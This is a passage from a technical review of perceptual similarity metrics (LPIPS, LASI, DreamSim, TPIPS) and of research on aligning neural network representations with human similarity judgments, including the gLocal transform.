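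Networks trained from scratch on human judgments did about as well on real algorithms as networks with learned weights, although the paper's introduction says that fitting a function directly to human judgments fails to generalise. AlexNet trained from scratch scored 65.2%, against 65.3% with learned weights, and for VGG the version from scratch was half a point ahead. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network transferred worst. It raised AlexNet's score on the artificial distortions by almost four points, close to the figure for people, but lowered its score on real algorithms from 65.0% to 64.3%. For VGG and a third network, SqueezeNet, fine-tuning still improved on the original, though by less than learning the weights alone. On real algorithms, no version scored more than two points above or below the original network. Training on about 300,000 judgments taught the networks a good deal about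 those particular distortions but little that carried over to new ones.

### Does perceptual similarity emerge from learning to predict?

In 2018, networks trained on quite different tasks scored about equally well on perceptual similarity. One trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs scored 68.1%, and one trained to generate images scored 68.4%, both close to AlexNet. Neither used human labels. Among networks of the same basic design, those better at classifying objects also tended to score better on perceptual similarity, with a correlation of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues concluded that perceptual similarity is a consequence of learning features that predict important structure in the world, rather than a separate ability. If that is right, better vision models should have more human-like distances without being trained for them.

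Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained 722 networks on ImageNet and scored them on BAPPS without learned weights. Among standard modern designs, the better classifiers were worse perceptual metrics. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of photographs correctly and scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2. All the modern networks scored below AlexNet's 68.9.

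Making the networks smaller raised the score up to a point. A ResNet with six layers reached 69.1, but with fewer layers both accuracy and the perceptual score fell. Stopping the training early worked even better. ResNets with 50 and 200 layers had their best perceptual scores within the first few passes over the training photographs, and the scores then dropped as accuracy rose. The researchers got the best score, 70.2, by stopping a six-layer ResNet's training early and averaging its features over all positions before comparing them. This matched the best version of LPIPS without training on any human similarity judgments.

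Kumar and colleagues found no link between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its perceptual score. This counts against the explanation that good classifiers learn to ignore noise and blur because they don't change what is in the picture. They also tried other formulas for comparing features, looked for the best single layer, reduced the number of categories and checked how much the networks relied on fine detail. None of these accounted for the pattern, and its cause remains unclear.

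The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. The modern networks still scored well above an untrained one, so learning to classify does bring features closer to human perception. Beyond a modest level of accuracy, though, further learning moves them slightly away from it. Zhang and colleagues had mostly older, weaker classifiers to test, and among those, agreement with human perception does rise with accuracy.

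A second challenge comes from Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, who used no deep features, and no training data either. Their metric is LASI (the Linear Autoregressive Similarity Index). For each pixel $i$, it finds the 12 weights that best predict the earlier pixels of the same image from their neighbours:

$$w_i = \arg\min_{w}\;\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} 0.8^{\,s(i,j)}\,\bigl(x_j - w\cdot n_j\bigr)^2$$

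Here $x_j$ is the value of an earlier pixel, $n_j$ holds the values of the 12 nearest pixels that come before it, and $w\cdot n_j$ is the prediction, a weighted sum of those 12 values. The factor in front makes nearby pixels count more, where $s(i,j)$ is the number of steps across and down from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. A pixel five steps away counts about a third as much as one at no distance. The 12 weights are pixel $i$'s embedding, and the distance between two images is the average distance between their embeddings at the same pixel. On the woven cloth, the weights would capture the alternation between light and dark threads, which blur destroys.

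LASI's published scores average 68.4% over the six BAPPS test sets, compared with 68.9% for AlexNet and 63.1% for a multi-scale version of SSIM. A metric can therefore match people on BAPPS about as well as AlexNet's features do without using a deep network. Like AlexNet, LASI works by prediction, but it predicts an image's pixels instead of its category. Using more neighbours improved both its predictions and its agreement with people, without the reversal that Kumar and colleagues found for classifiers. This fits the idea that perception follows from learning to predict, although the pixels of a single image are a much narrower target than "important structure in the world".

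Severo and colleagues also searched for images on which the two metrics disagree. Each metric exposed failures in the other, so they seem to pick up different things even though their scores are similar.

Each BAPPS triplet consists of a small image patch and two altered versions of it, so BAPPS scores don't measure whether a metric's distances between images with different content match human judgments. Novelty scores usually rely on those distances, because they compare a new image with familiar images of other things.

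### Shifts, rotations and stains

LPIPS compares two patches position by position, which makes it sensitive to shifts that people barely notice. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of image crops and asked whether the two were the same. They answered "the same" 93.3% of the time for identical crops, 80.7% for a one-pixel shift, and 56.0% for a two-pixel shift, even though they knew there might be a shift.

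Researchers moved the two distorted patches in each BAPPS triplet by one pixel, left the reference where it was, and counted how often a metric's choice of the closer patch reversed. On small patches, the choice reversed in 13.1% of cases for SSIM, 12.3% for pixel distance and 6.8% for the published LPIPS. PIM, a metric trained on neighbouring video frames, was the most stable at 1.6%. Neighbouring frames often differ by small movements, so PIM probably learned to tolerate them.

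Part of the problem is that many layers shrink their grids by keeping only every second position. If a row of activations is 0, 10, 0, 10, this gives 0, 0, but after a shift of one place it gives 10, 10. Averaging neighbouring values first gives 5, 5 in both cases. Ghildyal and Liu added this smoothing, called anti-aliasing, and changed how the network skips positions, pools values and pads the edges of images. On larger patches, the share of reversed choices fell from 2.58% to 0.66%, while agreement with people stayed almost the same (70.5% before and 70.4% after). They did not need to train on shifted images.

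Larger movements cause these metrics more trouble. In *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022) made pictures by hand to defeat them. They altered each picture while keeping it recognisably similar, then checked whether a metric still rated the altered version as closer to the original than unrelated images, such as a plain grey square.

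The deep metrics handled inverted black-and-white patterns with almost no difficulty, even though inversion makes the error at every pixel as large as possible, because many channels respond to lines and shapes whatever their colour. But when the researchers moved the only interesting region of a picture to another place, position-by-position comparison failed on all five examples with all three networks they tried. It also failed on many rotated pictures. Averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing, or sorting its values by size, fixed nearly all of these cases.

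The cure has its own cost. On pictures where the researchers changed the background colour and often added stains, averaged features failed more often than position-by-position comparison did, because the stains swamped the small interesting region. Ignoring position altogether would also be wrong, since people find a slightly moved picture more similar to the original than one that has moved a long way. (Deliberate changes too faint for people to notice can mislead deep metrics as well.)

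### DreamSim and mid-level similarity

LPIPS concerns distortions of image patches, while the THINGS triplets mostly concern broad categories. Neither covers intermediate kinds of similarity well. For example, two photographs of dogs can differ in pose, camera angle, coat colour or the number of dogs. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) calls these mid-level variations and introduces a dataset and a metric built around them.

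The NIGHTS dataset contains 20,019 image triplets, each made up of a reference and two variations, along with human judgments of which variation is more similar to the reference. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated all three images in a triplet from the same prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category name, so the images shared a category but could differ in every other way. The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and collected judgments in up to ten rounds, keeping only the triplets on which everyone so far had agreed. Each triplet in the final dataset has at least six unanimous votes.

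This filter was meant to capture judgments that are automatic and shared, and that don't depend on what a person decides to focus on. It also lets a perfect metric score close to 100% on NIGHTS, which no metric could do on BAPPS because people often disagree there. Scores of 96% on NIGHTS and 70% on BAPPS are therefore not on the same scale, and the NIGHTS scores don't measure performance on the roughly 80,000 triplets the filter removed.

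DreamSim begins with three pretrained networks. DINO learned from images without labels, and CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions. It joins their embeddings end to end into one long list and uses one minus the cosine as the distance. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on the NIGHTS answers with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original numbers in place and trains a small set of additional ones, about 0.67% of each model's total. The training loss is

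$$L = \max(0,\; 0.05 - \Delta d\cdot\bar y)$$

where $\Delta d = d_0 - d_1$ is the difference between the two images' distances from the reference, and $\bar y$ is 1 if people chose the second image and −1 if they chose the first. Suppose people chose the second image and the distances are 0.30 and 0.28. The network has the order right, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet no longer has any effect.

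| Metric | Agreement with people on NIGHTS (%) |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS | 70.7 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| DISTS | 86.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 |
| DINO | 90.1 |
| All three networks joined, no tuning | 90.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 |

Guessing gives 50%, so LPIPS is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Its design makes this expected, because if a dog turns its head or stands a little further to the left, the activations at many positions change, though a person sees much the same picture. DISTS, another learned metric, pools its features over the whole image and does much better. Most of the remaining gain comes from the large pretrained networks, which had already learned a good deal about pose and layout, and the tuning removes more than half of their remaining errors. DreamSim still scores 95.7% with its features compressed to 512 numbers, so the gain doesn't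 come from having more features.

To see what DreamSim relies on, Fu and colleagues altered images and counted how often its choices stayed the same. Replacing the foreground with random noise changed its choices more than replacing the background did, and mirroring the reference image had little effect. On random photographs, DreamSim's choices matched those of a simple colour comparison 58.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for LPIPS and 54.1% for OpenCLIP. DreamSim thus falls between LPIPS, which mostly responds to colour and texture, and OpenCLIP, which mostly responds to meaning.

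They also used each metric to find a picture's nearest neighbours in a large collection, which is how a novelty score works. On a set of sketches, cartoons and other depictions of everyday objects, people preferred DreamSim's neighbours 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%. This is better evidence for novelty detection than the triplet scores are, because neighbours in a large collection can be pictures of anything.

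Tuning on NIGHTS also improved agreement with people on BAPPS for nearly every network but lowered it on THINGS, so a network can move closer to people on one kind of similarity and further from them on another. Fu and colleagues suggest that people who judge quickly look at appearance more than at an object's category, but the design of NIGHTS may be enough to explain the drop. All three images in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same category prompt, so the training does not reward the network for keeping dogs closer to cats than to candelabras.

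### Where perceptual metrics stand in 2026

LPIPS is still routinely used eight years after its introduction. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) uses it to check how much of a picture an image editor preserves, alongside cosine similarities in the feature spaces of DINO and CLIP. Researchers increasingly use DreamSim as well, or prefer it to LPIPS, particularly where small misalignments are unavoidable. One example is novel view synthesis, where a program draws a scene from a camera position that nobody photographed. *MS-GS* (2025) reports that PSNR and SSIM fall steeply when the drawn view is off by a few pixels, while DreamSim barely changes but still responds to real blur.

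*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) traces the problem to the origin of the older metrics, SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, in image compression, where very subtle changes matter. In a rendered scene, it matters more whether the right objects are in the right places. The paper also notes that DreamSim is biased towards the foreground, so it penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background.

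*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared metrics on textures without collecting human judgments, assuming that two crops of the same real texture should look more alike to a person than a real crop and a computer-generated imitation. Across 10,000 pairs of each kind, DreamSim gave the real pairs the smallest distance more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS.

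None of these metrics accounts for how people may want different things from a comparison. *CLPIPS* (2026) says existing metrics still fall short of capturing judgments specific to a task or user, so it fine-tunes LPIPS on people's own rankings of generated images.

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* and question whether one number per pair of images is enough. Three of them also worked on LPIPS and had raised this problem in 2018 by asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The team collected about a million judgments on 24,342 triplets of generated images. For each question, people picked the odd one out in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background. Five people answered each question, and the researchers dropped an aspect if three or more couldn't tell. They chose images of middling difficulty because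 current models already do well when images differ greatly.

LPIPS and DreamSim cannot take into account which aspect is being compared, so each gives the same answer whether the question is about colour or pose. General-purpose AI models that accept both images and text can, but even the strongest ones often disagreed with people about the named aspect. TPIPS, the metric from the same study, narrowed this gap considerably. It is a model of the same type, fine-tuned on the new judgments using the softmax rule for odd-one-out choices.

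TPIPS was tested with three ways of comparing images. Comparing activations across several layers, as LPIPS does, offered no clear advantage. Feeding both images and the name of the aspect into the model together worked best. Embedding each image separately was less accurate but faster for searching large collections. In such a search, a photograph's nearest neighbours differ depending on whether images are compared by colour or by subject. Anyone using TPIPS to score novelty would therefore have to decide in advance which aspects count.

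## How closely do networks match human similarity judgments without being trained to?

Networks not trained on human similarity judgments still match them to some extent. On the THINGS triplets, where guessing gives 33.3% and the ceiling is about 66.7%, the untuned image networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* score between 34.84% and 51.24%. The best is a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling, and the worst barely beats guessing. Larger networks don't reliably match human judgments better, and neither do networks that classify photographs more accurately.

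### The first comparisons

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, made what they describe as the first formal comparison between deep networks' features and human psychological representations. They collected ten similarity ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs of 120 animal photographs. They then took features from three image classifiers trained on ImageNet and scored each pair's similarity as the inner product of the two photographs' features. R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that these scores account for, was 0.32 for CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.43 for VGG. Older hand-designed features, which record edges and small local patterns, reached only 0.008.

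Even VGG's features did not capture the main structure of the human ratings. In a map drawn from VGG's similarities, zebras still lay next to other zebras, but the large divisions between kinds of animal that were clear in the human map were mostly missing.

Peterson and colleagues then gave each feature its own weight and fitted the weights to the ratings:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

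Here $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for photograph $i$, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. The weights work like shrinking the colour axis in the earlier example of shape and colour. On pairs left out of the fitting, R² rose to 0.69, 0.72 and 0.84, and the large divisions reappeared. The features therefore already contained much of the information that people use, but in the wrong proportions. However, the left-out pairs came from the same 120 photographs as the fitted pairs, so this was an easier test than predicting ratings for new photographs.

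Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, repeated the study with 428,400 ratings of six sets of photographs: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Reweighting nearly doubled the variation explained in every set. But the weights did not carry over between sets. For example, weights fitted to fruits were of little use for animals. This is discouraging for novelty detection, because a new kind of input may come from a domain for which nobody has collected ratings.

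In 2017, Kamila Jozwik and colleagues compared untuned network features with people's similarity judgments of 92 photographs of objects. The late layers of AlexNet and VGG predicted the judgments better than most models built from labels for parts, colours and textures, but models built from category labels such as "animal" did better than any layer of either network.

### Size matters less than training

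These early studies covered only a few networks, so they couldn't show why some networks match human judgments better than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a much wider range on the THINGS triplets and on two sets of photographs that people had arranged on a screen by similarity.

A network's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted its odd-one-out accuracy (correlation 0.099). The odd-one-out format does not explain this weak correlation, because better classifiers did score higher on triplets made from the category labels of another image collection.

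Architecture made little difference either. Networks trained with the same objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) got similar odd-one-out scores across architectures, although some classified photographs much more accurately than others. When the researchers kept the architecture fixed and varied the objective, the scores differed substantially. They found no relationship between the number of parameters and how closely a network matched human judgments.

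Among networks trained without labels, the match to human judgments can depend heavily on the training objective. Many of these networks learn by pulling together the embeddings of two altered copies of a photograph, such as a crop and a recoloured version. Contrastive methods also push the embeddings of different photographs apart. Two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, matched human judgments better than three methods that only pull copies together, even though those three did better on ImageNet. Pushing photographs apart perhaps forces the network to represent how different they are, which is closer to what people judge in the odd-one-out task.

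Networks also generally matched people better when they were trained on images with captions, or on a private Google collection much larger than ImageNet. This advantage was inconsistent on the raw features but clear after the researchers fitted a linear adjustment to human answers. With the adjustment, all of these networks scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the caption-trained ones had training sets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. VICE, a model fitted directly to people's answers about the same objects, reaches about 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that still larger datasets would close the gap.

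The match was also uneven across concepts. Caption-trained networks represented animals well but were among the worst on vehicles before the adjustment. ImageNet-trained networks did poorly on animals and sports equipment. A single accuracy figure does not show these gaps, which matter for novelty because a network could place a strange animal sensibly but a strange vehicle badly.

One study did find a link between model size and alignment. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) measured how well 86 representations predicted people's choices as they learned a new task from images. All but one did better than chance, and large model size was among the factors associated with a better match. These tasks required people to learn a rule over many trials and generalise, whereas a triplet task asks for one quick comparison.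 The results resembled those of only two of the four similarity tasks that the study compared them with. Size may therefore help with some kinds of judgment and not others.

### Broad, fine and boundary distinctions

The THINGS triplets mostly test broad categories, so *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* introduces a dataset called Levels to separate three kinds of distinction. Coarse-grained triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The photographs come from ImageNet and are balanced across 717 groups of categories so that ImageNet's many dog breeds would not dominate. The final dataset has answers from 473 people, with five answers to each triplet.

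A network scores a point when it picks the same image as the majority of the five people. For a comparable human score, the researchers left out one person at a time and checked whether that person's answer matched the majority of the other four. This score describes a typical person, so a network can exceed it.

| Model | Training | Coarse-grained (%) | Fine-grained (%) | Class-boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
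| ViT-S (small) | ImageNet labels | 40.08 | 51.30 | 92.23 |
| ViT-B (medium) | ImageNet labels | 36.10 | 46.04 | 88.73 |
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet labels | 35.45 | 40.75 | 93.67 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 42.99 | 49.36 | 70.37 |
| SigLIP | Matching images and captions | 46.88 | 53.44 | 81.96 |
| DINOv1 | Images without labels | 52.44 | 62.92 | 90.09 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 57.38 | 57.72 | 89.74 |
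| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General-purpose | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| Typical person | | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

All the image networks in the table are Vision Transformers (ViTs). The paper's main text gives their coarse-grained range as 36.09% to 57.38%, but ViT-L scores slightly below that range in the detailed results.

Networks trained on ImageNet labels have the most uneven scores. They match or beat people at spotting which of three photographs belongs to a different category from the other two, but score close to chance when all three come from different categories. This is because their training rewards them for telling a lizard from a teapot, but not for placing the lizard nearer to a frog than to a fern. One of these networks placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The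 scores on the first task are also inflated, because it tests the category boundaries these networks learned in training.

Larger classifiers did worse on both the coarse and the fine triplets. The three ViTs differ only in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing networks from different laboratories. The result fits the finding that size alone does not help.

The same study compared the networks' uncertainty with people's response times. People took a median of 2.04 seconds on class-boundary triplets, 3.07 on fine-grained ones and 3.25 on coarse-grained ones, and they took longer on triplets they disagreed about. If a network's similarities resembled people's, its three similarity scores should be nearly equal on the triplets that take people longest. The correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times ranged from −0.014 to 0.184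 on coarse-grained triplets and from 0.208 to 0.432 on class-boundary ones.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose Google models that accept text and images, answered the same triplets from written instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of the typical person on coarse-grained triplets. But the figures come from stated answers, whereas a novelty score uses the distances between a model's internal features, and a model may reason its way to an answer that those distances would not give.

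### Language models and captions

A network's odd-one-out choices can also show which properties it relies on. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner and colleagues fitted one small set of dimensions to an image classifier's choices and another to people's. The network's dimensions were mostly visual, whereas people relied more on what the objects were. If the same holds for other classifiers, their novelty scores would tend to be too high for ordinary objects with an unusual colour or texture.

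Language may correct some of this, since words mostly name what things are. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects from language models and models that also accept images. The 66 dimensions they fitted to these choices were mostly easy to interpret, and the objects fell into groups much like those in human data. Like the Gemini scores, these results are based on the models' answers.

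*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) uses RSA to compare caption embeddings directly with human similarity judgments. Eight people had arranged 100 photographs on a screen by similarity. Each photograph had captions from five vision-language models and one written by a person, and language models trained only on text turned every caption into an embedding.

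Some combinations of captions and language-model embeddings matched human similarity judgments better than the features of every vision network in the study, including those trained with CLIP and DINO. The best combination, Pixtral captions embedded with Qwen3 Embedding, came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Language models fine-tuned to represent the meaning of whole sentences generally did better than those trained only to predict the next word. Machine-written captions did better than the human-written ones, which were short and less fluent.

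A language model that has never processed an image can therefore arrange photographs more as people do than a vision network can, provided that something else describes the photographs first. The description probably helps by leaving out most of what people ignore. Relying on captions could be a weakness for novelty detection, because a caption can only mention what its writer recognised and might describe an unfamiliar object as an ordinary one. The evidence is limited to 100 photographs, and the researchers kept the best-matching layer for each participant, which favours models with more layers.

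People in these studies never compared two pairs with no item in common, which computing a novelty score often requires. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) gave this task to 115 volunteers. Each made 25 comparisons, choosing the more similar of two pairs of words or pictures. Seven text-only embedding models matched people's choices in 57% to 69% of the comparisons, and five models that handle both text and images matched them in 52.2% to 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

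The gap between the two groups is hard to interpret because the text-only models were tested only on comparisons between pairs of words, while the other five were also tested on pictures and mixtures of the two. Those five scored even lower on word comparisons alone, some below 50%, and highest on pictures (58.5% to 63.5%).

When exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The dataset's counts imply that almost all of these comparisons mixed words and pictures, since each word-only or picture-only comparison received about nine or ten answers. Models that reach 51.5% to 56.1% on the mixed comparisons may therefore be close to the best possible score.

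The low agreement is probably because Li and colleagues paired words at random, so in many questions people had to judge which of two unrelated pairs was less unrelated. Novelty scores have the same problem when everything in the reference set is far from the new item. If people have no stable opinion about such distances, a network has no consistent judgments to match.

### Do models converge on one structure?

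Networks might come to match human similarity judgments as a side effect of getting better at describing the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, photographs and sentences are different projections of the same world, and a network that gets good enough at either has to capture the structure behind both. Larger models and more varied data and tasks would speed up this convergence.

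Many researchers accept that models resemble one another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

Some of the apparent similarity between models may come from how researchers measure it. They often score every layer of one model against every layer of the other and keep the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances to find a high score, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so larger models could appear more alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this with a shuffling test, which randomly assigns one model's embeddings to the wrong items, recomputes the score and repeats. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so the shuffled scores show how high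 a score chance alone would produce.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, the growth in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and two other measures of global structure. It remained for measures of neighbour overlap, which give the fraction of an item's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models (0.3 if 3 of 10 match). However, the distances to the neighbours did not converge in the same way.

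Two models could agree that a new photograph's nearest familiar neighbour is a certain picture of a fox and still disagree about whether the two are close enough for the photograph to count as familiar. Their novelty scores would then rank new inputs differently even though their neighbours matched.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) challenges this critique. It shows that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in global similarity, so the correction doesn't settle whether global structure converges. It also notes that the original evidence came from neighbour overlap, while the hypothesis is about a much stronger kind of agreement. For now, the evidence for shared neighbours is considerably stronger than for a shared global arrangement.

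*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training made language models less alike. Among models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics in the training data. If the study used the standard version of CKA, which is biased upward, that bias could also explain some of the untrained models' high score. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so similar representations did not mean that the models had the right answer.

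A philosophical objection applies even if the measurements are sound. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, since some of the similarity may be spurious correlation. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to look at how models use their representations in tasks.

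### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Even if the hypothesis is right and models converge, they may not converge on human similarity judgments. Two models that each pick people's most popular answer on 90% of triplets must agree with each other on at least 80%, because each departs from that answer on only 10%. But agreement between models doesn't imply agreement with people, since two identical models agree on every triplet whether they match people on 90% of them or on 30%.

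Models can share a structure for reasons that have little to do with people, since they often learn from overlapping images and text with similar objectives. Even a perfect model of the world's statistics could differ from human judgment. For example, a network may place lizards near plants because lizards appear among leaves in photographs, but people asked to pick the odd one out among a lizard, a fish and a fern will mostly ignore that association and choose the fern.

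The Levels results are hard to reconcile with strong convergence. Before tuning, similarity structures differed between networks trained with different objectives, especially the classifiers, and the networks' coarse-grained scores ranged from near chance to just below a typical person's. These networks are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently, but the measurement dispute has put in doubt whether agreement grows with size.

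A network that matched responses in the human brain would not necessarily match human similarity judgments. Peterson and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Marieke Mur and colleagues, which found that response patterns in people's inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, were more like those in monkeys than like people's own similarity judgments.

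## How can a network be trained to match human similarity judgments?

A network's features usually contain more of the information behind human similarity judgments than the distances computed from them reflect. Peterson and colleagues showed this in 2016 by giving each feature its own weight, and later researchers have made larger changes to the features or to the whole network. Collections of human judgments are small and mostly concern broad categories, so the main risk is that training on them can damage the finer distinctions the network learned from millions of photographs.

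### Fitting a linear transform to the answers

The simplest of the newer methods leaves the network unchanged and transforms each embedding $x$ into $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a square table of numbers and $b$ is a list of offsets. Each new feature is a weighted sum of all the old ones, whereas Peterson's weights could only rescale each feature separately. CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match photographs with captions, has embeddings of 768 numbers, so its $W$ has 589,824 entries.

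Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted this step to the THINGS answers in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. For each answer $s$ in the training data, the softmax rule for odd-one-out choices gives a probability $p_s$ that a person would answer that way. The researchers chose $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p_s + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

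The first term is the alignment loss, which is small when the rule gives high probabilities to the answers people gave. In the earlier example, the rule predicted that 67% of people would pick the candelabra and 9% the dog. Each person who picks the candelabra adds 0.41 to the sum, and each person who picks the dog adds 2.41. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, multiplied by a constant. It keeps the entries small so that $W$ doesn't overfit the training answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the result the naive transform.

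The transform raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices on held-out data from 46.71% to 60.13%, against a ceiling of about 66.7%. But it also changed which images the network placed closest together. Among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12.2% had the same nearest neighbour before and after the transform.

The features also became less useful. In a 5-shot test, a simple classifier learns from five labelled photographs of each class and then sorts new ones. CLIP ViT-L/14's 5-shot accuracy, averaged over several datasets, fell from 67.71% to 47.62%.

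Fitting a transform to human similarity judgments can change an image's nearest neighbour. Suppose one feature separates animals from tools and another separates beagles from basset hounds. Two beagles are at (1, 0) and (1.3, 0), and a basset hound is at (1, 1), so the first beagle's nearest neighbour is the other beagle, 0.3 away. THINGS has only one photograph per object and its triplets are random, so its answers depend a lot on the first feature and hardly at all on the second. If the transform doubles the first feature and the penalty shrinks the second to a tenth, the two beagles end up 0.6 apart and the basset hound, now 0.1 from the first beagle, becomes its nearest neighbour.

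### The gLocal transform

One remedy is to change the penalty. The naive transform's penalty pulls every entry of $W$ towards zero, which erases any feature that isn't needed to predict the human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead pulled $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which has the same number all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix multiplies all distances by the same factor, so every image keeps its neighbours. With this penalty, $W$ changes the features only where that helps predict the human answers. This version, the global transform, kept the nearest neighbour of 73.7% of the photographs.

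The gLocal transform adds a term that protects neighbourhoods directly. Its full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\lVert W - \bar w I\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the same alignment loss as before, which moves the broad categories to where people's answers place them. The last term is the global transform's penalty, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar w$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries. It keeps the new space close to a scaled copy of the old one. $\alpha$ sets how much the local term counts relative to the human answers.

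The local term uses ImageNet photographs, for which it needs no human judgments:

$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma^{*}_{ij}\,\log\sigma^{\dagger}_{ij}$$

For each of the $m$ photographs, a softmax turns that photograph's cosine similarities to all the others into shares that add up to one. Photograph $j$'s share for photograph $i$ is $\sigma^{*}_{ij}$ before the transform and $\sigma^{\dagger}_{ij}$ after it. The loss is smallest when the transform leaves the shares unchanged.

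The softmax first divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature, so that close neighbours get nearly all of the total share. With a temperature of 0.1, similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become shares of about 73%, 27% and 0.2%. Lowering the third photograph's similarity to 0.1 changes the first two shares by only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas swapping the first two photographs would change them a great deal. The local term therefore holds near neighbours in place while letting the alignment loss move distant groups.

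With this term, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, only slightly more than with the global transform, so most of the protection comes from the changed penalty.

| Network | Transform | Odd-one-out accuracy (%) | 5-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 52.78 | 53.05 |
| | Naive | 59.92 | 41.20 |
| | gLocal | 59.89 | 55.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 46.71 | 67.71 |
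| | Naive | 60.13 | 47.62 |
| | gLocal | 60.05 | 69.91 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion images | None | 47.50 | 71.10 |
| | Naive | 60.47 | 50.71 |
| | gLocal | 60.38 | 72.27 |

The naive and gLocal versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 differ by less than a tenth of a point in odd-one-out accuracy but by more than 22 points in 5-shot accuracy. A high alignment score on THINGS is therefore weak evidence that the features are useful for other purposes. The gLocal transform also improved alignment with other kinds of human data. It raised CLIP ViT-L/14's RSA score from 0.355 to 0.637 on one set of photographs that people had arranged on a screen and from 0.363 to 0.732 on another.

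The gains in 5-shot accuracy are modest and are largest on tasks where broad categories matter most. In one test, the classifier learns 13 broad groups of ImageNet categories from a few members of each group and must then recognise other members. CLIP ViT-L/14 improved from 65.34% to 71.94% on this test. On finer tasks, such as naming textures or sorting small photographs into 100 classes, the gains were about one percentage point or less, and the networks trained on the largest public sets of captioned images got slightly worse.

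The transform also improved anomaly detection for nearly all the caption-trained networks, but it did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that a linear transform can only bring out concepts the features already contain, and that ImageNet features may lack some of the concepts people use.

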